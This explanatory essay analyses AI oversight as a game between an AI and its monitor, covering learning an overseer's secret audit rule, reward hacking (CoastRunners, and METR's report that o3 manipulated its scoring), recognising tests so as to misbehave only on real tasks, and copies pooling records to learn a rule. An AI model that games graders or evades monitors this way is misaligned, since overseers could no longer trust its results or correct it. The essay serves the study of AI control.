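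A much larger study seems to contradict this. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models play 38 games and reports that they come close to the ideal lottery in matching pennies. But Affonso shuffled the labels and the order of the options, so a model that always picked the first option would appear to choose each move half of the time. Foster found that Gemma did this in the version with equal prizes, picking the first option in all 1,440 of its replies as one of the players.

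### Training as memory

So far the model has had to learn the overseer's rule during use, but it can also learn the rule in training if developers score many thousands of attempts with the same automatic grader. Training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A 14-billion-parameter model with 16 bits per weight has 224 billion bits of weights, so the 21,000 bits of a 1,000-state rule would take up a negligible fraction. During use, the model then only has to keep track of the rule's current state, which takes 10 bits.

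Training also removes most of the penalty for getting caught, because a failed attempt only lowers a score. But it doesn't make every rule learnable. For example, a combination lock with a 20-move code and two options per move has about a million possible codes. A million training attempts with random moves would have about a 61 percent chance of finding the code at least once. With 40 moves, the chance would be about one in a million.

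Researchers call it reward hacking when a model learns to exploit a flaw in its grader instead of doing the intended task. In 2016, OpenAI trained a program on the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which awards points for hitting targets along the course. The program learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same three targets whenever they reappeared. It never finished the race, but it scored about 20 percent more than human players. Its strategy was a short cycle of moves timed to the state of the game, and a best response to a fixed automaton can take the same form.

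Later models do this in ordinary programming work. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 manipulated its scoring in about 30 percent of runs on one set of research tasks, but in under 1 percent of runs on another. METR tentatively attributed the difference to o3 being able to see the whole scoring program in the first set. This fits the theory, in which an AI that has read the rule can skip the difficult search for its flaws.

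It is less clear how well reward teaches a model to follow a hidden state. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) trained models on tasks governed by hidden automata and found that how far the models had to count limited them more than the number of states or the size of the model. A three-billion-parameter language model already carried some information about the state before this training. A simple test could read the state of a five-state counter from the model's internal activity with 61 percent accuracy, compared with 20 percent for guessing. In at least one experiment, training neither added nor removed this information. However, the language model had to act without writing anything down, while an agent that keeps notes can store the state in its text.

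An exploit stored in a model's weights works only as long as the overseer in deployment resembles the grader used in training. If the overseer draws a new secret rule after training ends, the model has to learn that rule during deployment.

### Tests that the AI can recognise

An overseer often checks an AI with artificial tasks, and an AI that recognises them can behave well only on those tasks. Suppose the AI gains from a violation if the chance that a task is a test is below 20 percent, but not otherwise, and the overseer makes 20 of every 100 tasks tests. If the AI recognises half of the tests and never mistakes a real task for one, 90 tasks remain that it doesn't suspect. Only 10 of these are tests, so the chance that one of them is a test is about 11 percent, and the AI gains from a violation.

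If the AI also suspects half of the real tasks, its suspicion doesn't help it distinguish tests from real tasks, and every task again carries a risk of 20 percent. Deterrence therefore depends on whether the AI suspects tests more often than real tasks. To find out, the overseer has to count how often the AI suspects each.

This problem is extreme in the game experiments, because the models knew they were playing a game. Foster told the model at the start of the prompt that it was taking part in a decision-making study. The results show what models can do when asked to play, which may differ from how they treat an overseer at work.

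### When the assumptions fail

Most of the theorems use average payoff, which is misleading if a single act can cause a catastrophe. Suppose an overseer inspects 99 percent of dangerous actions and blocks every violation it finds. If the AI attempts 100 violations, the chance that at least one gets through is 63 percent, even though the overseer's average payoff is high. An AI that needs only one success also doesn't need a strategy that exploits the rule forever, so limiting its memory helps less than the theorems suggest.

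The theory also usually assumes a single AI, while a company may run thousands of copies of the same model. If the copies share their records, each can learn from the others' catches. Against a ten-state rule in the audit, an AI using the majority vote described earlier is caught at most 79 times. An overseer who withdraws each copy after its first catch can stop a single AI from learning this way. But a fleet of 1,000 copies would lose at most 79, and the remaining copies, at least 921, would know the rule, provided the copies care about the fleet's success and not just their own survival.

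The overseer can use the copies' similarity by withdrawing the whole fleet after the first catch, which puts the copies back in the position of a single AI. Giving each copy separate secret rules also helps, because what one copy learns about its own rules doesn't reveal the others' rules. When the overseers are copies of one model, their similarity puts them at risk because, as Foster points out, an opponent can learn the habits of one copy and use them against all the rest.

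Not knowing the AI's payoffs is mainly a problem for deterrence. Those payoffs may change with each new version, so an inspection rate that deterred one version might be too low for the next. In Affonso's cooperation games, GPT-4o Mini cooperated in 50 percent of its choices and the later GPT-5 Nano in 1.5 percent. Among Google's models, the rate rose from 8 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57 percent for Gemini 3 Flash.

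### Does the AI pursue a goal against the overseer at all?

The theory assumes that the AI takes every chance to gain at the overseer's expense. Affonso's games had a known last round, in which a player who cares only about its own payoff should betray. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half of the time through round 9 and never in round 10. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 57 percent of its last rounds, and GPT-5 Nano rarely cooperated in any round. So only some of the models behaved like the self-interested player in the theory. Affonso ran only one trial per condition for the frontier models, and a model's choices in a game may be weak evidence of how it behaves at work.

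If the AI is not trying to evade the checks, preparing for an adversary wastes effort. Its mistakes will not shift to whichever log the overseer leaves unread, so the overseer can read the log where most of them occur instead of choosing one by coin toss.

Incentives can also backfire. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated in 14 percent of rounds after its opponent cooperated and in 22 percent after its opponent betrayed it. An overseer who rewarded good conduct with cooperation would get less good conduct from this model.

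### A model of oversight as cooperation

Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, assume instead that the AI and the overseer can learn to work together. Their main concern is an overseer who trusts the AI too much or can't keep up with it. At each step, the AI chooses whether to act on its own or ask, and the overseer simultaneously chooses whether to trust or oversee. The overseer can change or stop an action only if the AI asks and the overseer chooses to oversee.

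The main theorem requires the game to have a potential, a single function Φ that rises and falls with each player's payoff whenever that player alone changes strategy. The players' long-run payoffs then have the form

AI's payoff = Φ + a term that depends only on the overseer's strategy

overseer's payoff = Φ + a term that depends only on the AI's strategy

If the AI gains by acting on its own more often, Φ must have risen, because the AI can't affect the other term in its payoff. The overseer's payoff also contains Φ. A further assumption about the burden of asking keeps the overseer's other term from falling, so in this game the AI never gains from more autonomy at the overseer's expense.

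The two-log audit can't have a potential. Suppose the step is in log A and the overseer is reading that log. The AI gains 1 by moving the step to log B, the overseer gains 1 by following, the AI gains 1 by moving the step back, and the overseer gains 1 by following again. Φ would then have risen by 4, even though both players are back where they started. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the kind of conflict that the bounded-memory results describe.

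Overman and Bayati treat their assumptions as a specification, which a designer meets by choosing suitable rewards and penalties. In a simple grid world, an AI whose original route led through lava learned to ask the overseer near the lava, and the overseer learned to step in there. The trained pair avoided the lava and still reached the goal, even though the overseer only chose among safe moves at random. In a second experiment, Overman and Bayati trained two 30-billion-parameter language models, one as the AI and one as the overseer, and reduced safety violations in tasks that used software tools.

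A designer can set the rewards in training but can't be sure the AI will end up wanting what those rewards encourage. An AI with other goals could stop asking, and under this game's rules the overseer would then have no way to intervene.
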